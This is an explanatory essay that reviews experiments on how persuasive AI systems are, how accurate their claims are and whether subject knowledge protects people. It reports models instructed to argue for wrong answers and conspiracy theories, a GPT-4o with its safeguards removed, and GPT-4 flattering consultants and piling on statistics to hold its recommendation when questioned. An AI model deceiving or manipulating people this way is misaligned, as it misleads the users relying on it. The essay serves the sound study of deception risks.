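The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it. This suggests that the unrestricted AI's advantage came more from information than from warmth.

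Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. That figure is based on group averages, so the number of claims would predict the outcome of a single conversation much less well. It is also a correlation, since nobody changed the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

Making more claims could persuade people for several reasons. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The last would be the most useful to a deceiver, because it would work even if the listener didn't properly take in any of the arguments.

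An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 LLMs talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. It randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Some psychological strategies did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. This fits the finding above that emotional tactics added little in short conversations with AI advisers.

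The models became less accurate when they packed in more claims. When one version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

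The inaccuracy may be a side effect rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

A persuader can benefit from these techniques without an expensive model. The same researchers took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop and had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. With this addition, the small model was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

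People mostly didn't notice the false claims, so they had little reason to trust a persuader less for making more of them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some participants may have noticed an error and put it down to an honest mistake, so the correlation could understate how many errors they caught. Even so, how strongly participants felt lied to was a very poor guide to how much false information they had heard.

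This makes it harder to follow Levine's advice to judge what people say rather than how they say it. Checking a claim takes knowledge or time, and a person who is given 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply.

### Tailoring to the individual

The evidence that an AI is more persuasive when it knows more about a person is weaker than commonly thought, although an adviser who knows the saver well should be able to choose better arguments for her.

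In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate briefly with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents had personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. This figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of tailoring arguments to the participant. To isolate the effect of tailoring, GPT-4 with the information has to be compared with GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but they corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The odds were 49% higher with the information, but the range of plausible values ran from 3% lower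 to 128% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a sample large enough to detect a much smaller effect. They gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and also trained models on political and demographic information. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The two studies don't really conflict, because the first was too imprecise to rule out an effect this small.

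In *Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tried to change how 113 people divided imaginary resources between options such as three training programmes. Some versions of the agent had information about the user, and others had information about the subject. Without extra information, the agent achieved 6.4% of the largest possible shift towards the option it recommended. With information about the subject it achieved 9.3%, and with information about the user 11.0%. Both kinds of information seemed to help partly by improving people's opinion of the agent. But the study had limited statistical power, and the effect of subject information was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of their attitude scales.

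Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalized for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. An adviser who wrongly assumes the saver cares about leaving money to her grandchildren might persuade her less than one who doesn't mention her family.

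There is still little research on personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested it. The existing experiments test whether it helps to have information about someone before the conversation starts, but any LLM can adapt to what the person says once it has started. In the conversations that Vonschallen and colleagues examined, the agent personalized 18% of its messages without advance information and 48% with it. The small effect of advance information therefore doesn't show that adapting to the listener is useless. The experiments also don't cover someone who has spent weeks becoming the target's friend, or who uses personal information to decide whom to approach, as the romance-baiting scammers did.

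### Whether truth helps the persuader

Some findings suggest that persuasion works mainly through facts and evidence. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls such findings good news for human rationality. People seem to change their minds when given reasons, even on political issues where they might be expected to resist. But whether this protects them from deception depends on whether better reasons are available for true conclusions than for false ones, and whether people can tell the difference.

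In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paying them for right answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

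| Share of correct answers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones.

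Persuaders did find it easier to argue for the truth, and were roughly twice as successful at winning people over to a right answer as to a wrong one, presumably because most people knew something about many of the questions. Quiz takers on their own got 70.2% of answers right and 29.8% wrong. Claude's honest arguments lowered the share of wrong answers by 12.2 points, or about 41% of it, and its deceptive arguments lowered the share of right answers by 15.1 points, or about 22% of it. For human persuaders, the equivalent figures were 26% and 11%.

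Claude also lost influence during the quiz, but only when it argued for wrong answers. Its success rate at this fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the human persuaders' stayed level. The decline may have come from quiz takers who noticed that Claude was deceiving them. When they stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This protects people only if they know enough to catch at least one deception, and it may not help the saver, who will probably choose a retirement fund only once.

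Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did, and Liu and colleagues suggested that it persuaded people partly by sounding certain. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to AI in general, since the models in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than the humans and were still more persuasive.

Few people know enough to refute a conspiracy theory, so conspiracy theories are a harder test than quiz questions, whose answers people may already know. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with an LLM that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The researchers allowed the models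 to invent evidence, except in the version that had to be accurate.

| Change in belief (points) | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

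The first two rows show no reliable advantage for either side. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants in the first experiment rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, less adversarial and no more biased than the one that refuted it. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite instructions to promote it, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

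More lying did not clearly produce more persuasion. When promoting the theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 41% of the time, but Claude raised belief more. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the share of false claims it made for the theories from 23% to 6%, and reduced the average increase in belief by about two-thirds. Part of that reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model made no attempt to promote the theory. In these it often began to set out the facts and then argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. A persuader who sticks mostly to true statements can therefore still mislead people, though less effectively. Costello and colleagues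 call this paltering, and the adviser who showed the saver eight genuine reports out of twenty did something similar.

Follow-up conversations to correct the AI's claims favored the truth, although the initial persuasion had not. The researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have lied to them, and a second LLM then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a follow-up conversation of this kind, and the effect of the original arguments persisted.

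But these were nearly ideal conditions for correction. The correction came within minutes, from researchers who admitted the deception, and the second model had a full transcript of what the first had said. Someone who has just put savings into a bad fund is unlikely to get a similar correction, and even if they did, they wouldn't get the exit charge back.

Costello and colleagues found that truth had two other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model.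 People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than what they privately believe. That could slow the spread of a false theory, but it doesn't help someone making a private decision about money.

### When a convincing case is weak evidence

A convincing case has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, and a persuader's skill can lower it.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an ordinary persuader can make a case that the saver finds convincing for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If she hears a convincing case for a claim she had thought equally likely to be true or false, the likelihood ratio is 3:

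0.60 / 0.20 = 3, so her confidence rises from 50% to 75%

Now suppose a much more skilled persuader can do this for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones:

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, so her confidence rises from 50% to about 51%

The second case should hardly change her mind, even though it might feel more convincing to her than the first. The persuader became better at arguing for both true and false claims, but improved proportionally much more on the false ones, where there was more room to improve. This made the persuader's arguments worse evidence.

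If a case fails to convince her, she should still lower her confidence in the claim from 50% to 33%, because either persuader fails half as often when the claim is true as when it is false (40% against 80% for the ordinary persuader, 5% against 10% for the skilled one). But the ordinary persuader fails 60% of the time overall and the skilled one only 7.5%, so she would rarely get this evidence from a skilled persuader.

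Liu and colleagues' quiz gives a rough idea of the real numbers. Human persuaders won people over to right answers 26% of the time and to wrong ones 11% of the time, a ratio of about 2.4. For Claude, the figures were 41% and 22%, a ratio of about 1.9. A quiz taker who would otherwise be wrong 30% of the time should therefore have been about 50% confident in the opposite answer after a human had won them over, and about 45% confident after Claude had. This fits the argument, but the difference between the ratios could easily be due to chance. Both ratios are far from 1.06, so being won over by Claude was still evidence that the new answer was right, but not enough to justify changing an answer.

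When a listener can check every step of an argument, as with a short mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who made it or how skilfully. But most arguments about investments or politics rest on facts that the listener takes on trust, and they can mislead by leaving things out. The less of an argument the listener can check, the more she has to consider how easily someone could have produced it for a false conclusion.

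The calculation also assumes that the persuader would argue for the claim whether or not it was true. If a skilled persuader argued only for things they had carefully established, their arguing for a claim would itself be strong evidence that it was true. Skill is a problem for the listener mainly when she doesn't know whether the persuader chose the conclusion because it was true.

This advice is hard to follow, because she has to discount an argument even though she finds it convincing. If she discounted every good argument she couldn't check, she would also have to ignore her doctor. The advice makes most sense for large decisions where the other party gains from a particular answer.

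### Reach, attention and time

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people in experiments, but doubt that it will have as much effect outside them. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is harder to get someone's attention than to be persuasive, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

The experiments largely avoid the problem of getting people's attention by paying them to take part. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that persuasion was most effective in long, information-dense conversations, and that it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have these outside a survey experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern about their 14-minute discussions. They add that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. People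 might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as AI-generated, though labeling AI messages hasn't had this effect so far.

Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate that, including this cost, AI would persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving would be useful to campaigns but would hardly transform them.

Simon's other claim, that established views are hard to change, fits the experiments less well, since the AI converted nearly half of those who initially disagreed. But much of the change didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.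 In the donation experiment, participants could give part of a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

An effect of 1.9 points after one short conversation isn't trivial, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The companies that run these chatbots don't need to compete for attention the way a political campaign does. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether people would become more resistant, as the quiz takers did when Claude argued for wrong answers.

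The sceptics' case is strongest for elections, where a persuader has to reach millions of mostly uninterested people and keep them convinced until they vote. It is weaker for fraud and high-pressure selling. A scammer needs only a few people to reply, and the romance-baiting compounds had already found ways to hold victims' attention for weeks. The adviser's task is easier still, because the saver came to him with a question and he only has to keep her convinced until she signs.

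## Whether knowing the subject protects

Suppose the adviser tells the saver that she can leave the managed fund at any time without charge. If she has no idea whether this is true, she might start at 50%, and an assurance with a likelihood ratio of 4 would make her 80% confident. If she has read the terms and is 95% sure there is a charge, the same assurance raises her confidence that she can leave free of charge from 5% to only about 17%.

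The simple argument for subject knowledge is that a false claim contradicts something the listener knows, so the speaker has to be very credible to be believed. But the calculation assumes that the saver remembers the terms while the adviser is talking, and that the terms can show whether the adviser's claims are true.

### Known but not used

In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the man with the ark was Noah. The question directs attention to the number of animals, and Moses fits the story well enough that people miss the error.

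Repetition can also lead people to overlook what they know. Statements seem truer to people who have encountered them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested the assumption that this happens only when people have no better evidence. Students rated how interesting each statement in a list was, then rated the truth of a longer list that repeated some of them. Some of the false statements contradicted common knowledge, such as one that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. A final quiz checked which of the right answers each student knew.

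Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who knew the right answer. Fazio and colleagues argue that repeated statements are easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. They compared two mathematical models of the students' answers. In one, people rely on ease only when they can't find the answer in memory. In the other, which fitted better, they may rely on ease without searching their memory.

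Because the quiz came last, the false statements could have affected the students' answers to it. Fazio repeated the experiment with the quiz first and reported in 2020 that the effect was still there.

The effect makes a known falsehood seem truer, but doesn't necessarily make people believe it. A student who rates the sari statement slightly higher the second time may still think it false. The saver is unlikely to forget an exit charge she read about yesterday just because the adviser keeps mentioning "flexible access". She is at more risk if she read the terms months ago and only half remembers them.

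Prompting people to think about accuracy can help. In another 2020 paper, Brashier, Emmaline Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh asked some people to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it, and others to judge how interesting it was. Among those who judged truth, repetition didn't make false statements seem truer if they had the knowledge to reject them. The prompt didn't help with statements they knew nothing about. It seems to work by getting people to use their knowledge when they first read a statement, and an adviser with something to hide has no reason to give such a prompt.

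### Knowledge and the AI's lead

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether 14 characteristics of their participants affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two clearly did, and one of them was knowledge of the issue. The AI moved opinions 7.0 points further than the humans did among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge, and 5.4 points further among people at the 75th.

These figures measure only how much further the AI moved people than human persuaders did, not how far it moved them in total. A 7-point difference could mean that humans moved a group by 5 points and the AI moved it by 12, or that the shifts were 10 and 17. So we can't tell from this whether well-informed people were harder to persuade overall. The figures do suggest that greater knowledge removed a bit less than a quarter of the AI's additional effect.

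Even this may not be protection against deception. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information, and someone who already knows the issue has less to learn from it. Knowing the issue would therefore weaken the effect of true claims as well as false ones.

Some evidence suggests that listeners weren't using their knowledge to filter out false claims. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If people had been rejecting the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. Thirteen averages can't establish this firmly, but it fits with participants' poor sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. People who know a fair amount about immigration policy, for example, can rarely tell from that knowledge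 whether a particular statistic about it is right.

### Doubting the numbers but believing the story

People can also notice that a claim is dubious and still accept the conclusion. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 602 people short arguments written by Claude Sonnet 4 about ten issues, including lab-grown meat and a ban on selling petrol cars. Most participants saw arguments built on one of eight deceptive strategies, one group saw a combination of three, and a control group saw arguments that relied only on facts. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each argument. Half the arguments opposed what they already thought.

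When an argument opposed people's existing view, two strategies moved them significantly more than the factual arguments did. Inventing or cherry-picking evidence shifted people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and keeping the central claim vague while challenging opponents to disprove it did so 57.3% of the time. The rates were much lower when the argument supported people's existing view (35.2% and 28.2%), though someone who already agrees has less room to move up the scale.

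Before each argument, participants rated their familiarity with the topic. Those who were more familiar shifted less when an argument opposed their view. For each standard deviation increase in familiarity, the shift was about 0.36 points smaller for invented evidence and 0.67 points smaller for the vague claims.

This is the best evidence so far that subject knowledge protects people from deceptive arguments. But people familiar with a topic may hold firmer opinions about it, and would then resist honest arguments too. The link was stronger for these two strategies than on average, which suggests that more than stubbornness was involved. However, these strategies also moved people most, so there was more of an effect for familiarity to reduce.

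Yeo and colleagues then asked ten people to think aloud while reading. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but thought that, numbers aside, the situation could be possible. Another, who strongly opposed the ban on petrol cars, read an invented claim that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. This reader doubted the figure but found the general argument plausible, and moved from strong opposition to neutral.

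That is partly reasonable, since electric cars have no exhaust fumes whatever the correct figure is. But a figure that looks invented is also a reason to doubt whoever supplied it. These readers discounted the number but not the rest of the argument, even though much of it rested on the same writer's word. In the main study, the most common reason people gave for changing their minds was that the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning (52.8%).

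*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an explanation adds to the effect of a false claim on people's beliefs. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each one true or false, sometimes deceptively, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early LLM.

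| Change in belief (points) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

In this experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points per standard deviation, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation can make people feel they know more about a subject. Believing the explanation could therefore have raised their knowledge ratings.

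Yeo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about familiarity first, so I expect their result to be the better guide to how well knowledge protects people. But neither study tested what people knew, and self-ratings partly measure confidence.

A little knowledge could help mislead a reader, as in an example invented by Danry and colleagues. A false headline blames vaccine production for the climate crisis, and an AI system explains that production involves lyophilization and chromatography. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that the processes cause significant emissions. A reader who remembers the terms from a biology course could confirm that part of the explanation and feel reassured. To reject the conclusion, the reader would need to know roughly how much the processes emit.

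People did seem to catch some bad reasoning. Some of GPT-3's explanations would not have supported the verdict even if they were true, and people believed false headlines 0.35 points less after reading these explanations than after reading logically valid ones. People can spot such a gap without knowing the subject. But a capable deceiver can avoid the gap by reasoning correctly from a false premise, and then the listener needs to know that the premise is false.

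### Financial knowledge and investment fraud

Knowing about finance may not protect people well from investment fraud. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found victims knew more about finance than other people. The earlier researchers' explanation was that people who know a field feel competent in it, overestimate how well they can make decisions, and become more selective about the information they look for.

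Overconfidence may well play a part, but the comparison doesn't establish it. People who know about finance are more likely to invest, and so more likely to come across fraudulent investments. With some invented numbers:

| | Know finance well | Know little about finance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Receive a fraudulent offer | 300 | 100 |
| Share of those who accept it | 10% | 20% |
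| Victims | 30 | 20 |

Here 60% of the victims know finance well, even though knowledge halves the risk for anyone who receives an offer. Victims may also have learned about finance after losing their money. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's knowledge first and then compare those who received similar offers.

But Christian Engels, Kamlesh Kumar and Dennis Philip reported in 2020 that people with more financial knowledge were slightly more likely to detect fraud, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of knowledge. This is also a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that learning about finance generally makes people easier to defraud.

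A small benefit is unsurprising, because much of what people learn about finance doesn't help them judge whether an offer is genuine. Junger and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a field from knowledge of the frauds within it. Someone who understands compound interest and diversification may recognize an impossible return, but that understanding won't help them recognize that the website showing their balance is fake.

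### Professionals checking an AI's work

Professionals might do better, since they know far more than the general public and checking is part of their job. A study of management consultants, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, suggests that checking an LLM by questioning it can go badly. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may cover only those who tried to validate the model's answers.)

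When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 responded with more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to its own credibility. The consultants' expertise helped them ask good questions, but they were relying on GPT-4 to check its own answer.

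The study is more informative about GPT-4 than about the consultants. Walsh describes the model's tactics but does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of them. The company was fictitious, so the consultants could not have known anything about its brands beyond what the task supplied.

Trials with doctors measure the effect on decisions. In several, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice and let them think it was an AI's honest suggestion, though the AI systems themselves didn't set out to deceive anyone. One trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and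 about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably around 28 points, assuming both groups did equally well on the rest.

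The trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the difference may come from the help that right advice gave. But wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

More experienced doctors seem to resist wrong advice better, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

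| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good medical product's would be, so the figures are a poor estimate of the harm in ordinary practice. They are more relevant to a deceiver who first earns trust with accurate advice, much as romance-baiting scammers earn it by letting victims withdraw small sums.

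Other studies of expertise are less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies of how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than novices in four, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. Following advice less often also doesn't show that experts can tell good advice from bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, who may have had little to gain from them.

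The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone.

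When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (30.6%). Among those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 80.0% gave the wrong one at the top. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made these errors on different cases in each format, and on only four to seven of the 20. Some radiologists may also have reached the wrong diagnosis on their own.

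Even so, detailed reasoning didn't seem to make wrong diagnoses more convincing to radiologists, whereas Danry and colleagues found that explanations made falsehoods more convincing to the general public. The radiologists could compare each step with the scan, while someone reading a headline usually had only the explanation. GPT-4's reasoning was also meant to reach the right diagnosis, and reasoning designed to mislead might have been harder to fault.

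Doctors can also do better when something directs their attention to the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three with deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The gain resembles the effect of asking people to judge accuracy in the repetition experiments. But the ratings also gave doctors new information, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from using what they already knew.

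### Knowledge that can settle the claim

Subject knowledge helps most when it is specific enough to contradict the claim, comes to mind when the listener hears the claim, and makes the claim easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes that experts can recall relevant knowledge more quickly than novices. But the doctors in Pakistan presumably had most of the medical knowledge they needed, and many still missed the errors.

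Knowing that funds often have exit charges prompts the saver to ask about them, and knowing this fund's actual charge lets her reject a false answer. Neither helps with the adviser's true but misleading statement about the fund's growth. To recognize that it is misleading, she has to know how the market did and think of it when he doesn't mention it.

A persuader who makes many false claims takes a greater risk of running into something the listener knows. Suppose an AI system makes 37 claims in a conversation, 11 of them false, and the saver knows enough to recognize one false claim in five. If her chances of recognizing each are independent, she has a 91% chance of catching at least one:

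1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91

How much this protects her depends on what she concludes from it. If she only ignores the claim she caught, as some of Yeo and colleagues' readers did with doubtful statistics, she may still believe the other ten. But one error doesn't prove dishonesty. If an honest but careless system got 4 of the 37 claims wrong, she would have a 59% chance of catching at least one error. Catching an error would be only about 1.5 times as likely with the less accurate system.

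Some errors are stronger evidence of deception than others. An adviser might honestly misremember the year his fund opened, but he is much less likely to be honestly wrong about its exit charge, which he should know and has a reason to hide.

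## Whether knowing the deceiver's methods protects

People can also recognize a fraud from its methods, and many say this has saved them. Junger and colleagues analysed a survey of 2,864 people in the Netherlands, of whom about 42% had come across an attempted fraud in 2020 and 16% had fallen for one. The researchers asked people who had escaped a fraud to describe it in their own words and say why it had failed. Of the 934 who gave usable answers, 69% said they had recognized it as a fraud. Some also noticed a mistake, such as a bill for something they had never ordered (28%), or felt that something was wrong (26%). Only 4% looked for information online.

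### Did knowledge save them?

Junger and colleagues then checked how many of these people had been victims of any fraud during the same year.

| What people said had protected them | Victims in 2020, among those who named it | Victims in 2020, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Distrust | 26.5% | 16.7% |
| Checking information | 27.0% | 16.9% |

People who named knowledge had 0.43 times the risk of falling victim to fraud of those who didn't. "Knowledge" is defined more broadly here than in the 69% figure, because it includes people who noticed a mistake, followed a personal rule, or knew that a relative wouldn't write that way. Junger and colleagues concluded that knowing about fraud is the best way to avoid it.

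The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Everyone in it had escaped the fraud they described, so the losses came from other frauds, some of which may have happened earlier. Someone who lost money in March might be warier in October because of that loss, and explain an escape by saying "I didn't trust it".

Hindsight bias could also contribute, since some answers the researchers counted as knowledge were little more than an immediate sense that something was wrong. People who had recently lost money may have been less willing to claim they knew.

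People also encounter different kinds of fraud. Among those who described a phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into giving away a password or other details, 84% said they had recognized the fraud. Among those who described an investment fraud, 49% did. In an invented example, 800 people mostly get clumsy phishing emails. Of these people, 90% name knowledge, and 12% fall for some fraud during the year. Another 200 often buy from or invest with strangers online, where the frauds are more convincing. Of these, 40% name knowledge, and 45% become victims. Even if knowledge made no difference within either group, 15% of the people who named it would be victims, compared with 32% of those who didn't. This result is close to the real one.

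The figures for distrust and checking are harder still to interpret. The researchers counted these strategies only for people who hadn't also named knowledge, so the comparison group consisted mostly of people who had named it. People are also more likely to check an offer when they can't tell whether it is genuine. The table therefore doesn't show that checking is dangerous.

Of the 393 victims who answered questions about their most important fraud, 78% said they had noticed nothing wrong, even in hindsight. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this. The result suggests that knowing a deceiver's methods might help by giving people a reason to become suspicious, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

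### Recognizing a tactic

In the persuasion knowledge model, what a tactic means to the target changes when she recognizes it. If an adviser mentions that his offer closes on Friday, a saver who doesn't recognize the tactic learns only about the offer, while one who does may also conclude that he wants to hurry her. The deadline could be real, but she now has a reason to ask why he mentioned it.

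The difficulty is recognizing the tactic in time. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed preparing people in advance, much as a vaccine does. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the two usual elements of this "inoculation": a warning that someone may try to mislead you, and a weakened version of the misleading argument with its refutation, which people can read or practise producing themselves. In a study on climate change, for example, researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead them, and gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it at full strength.

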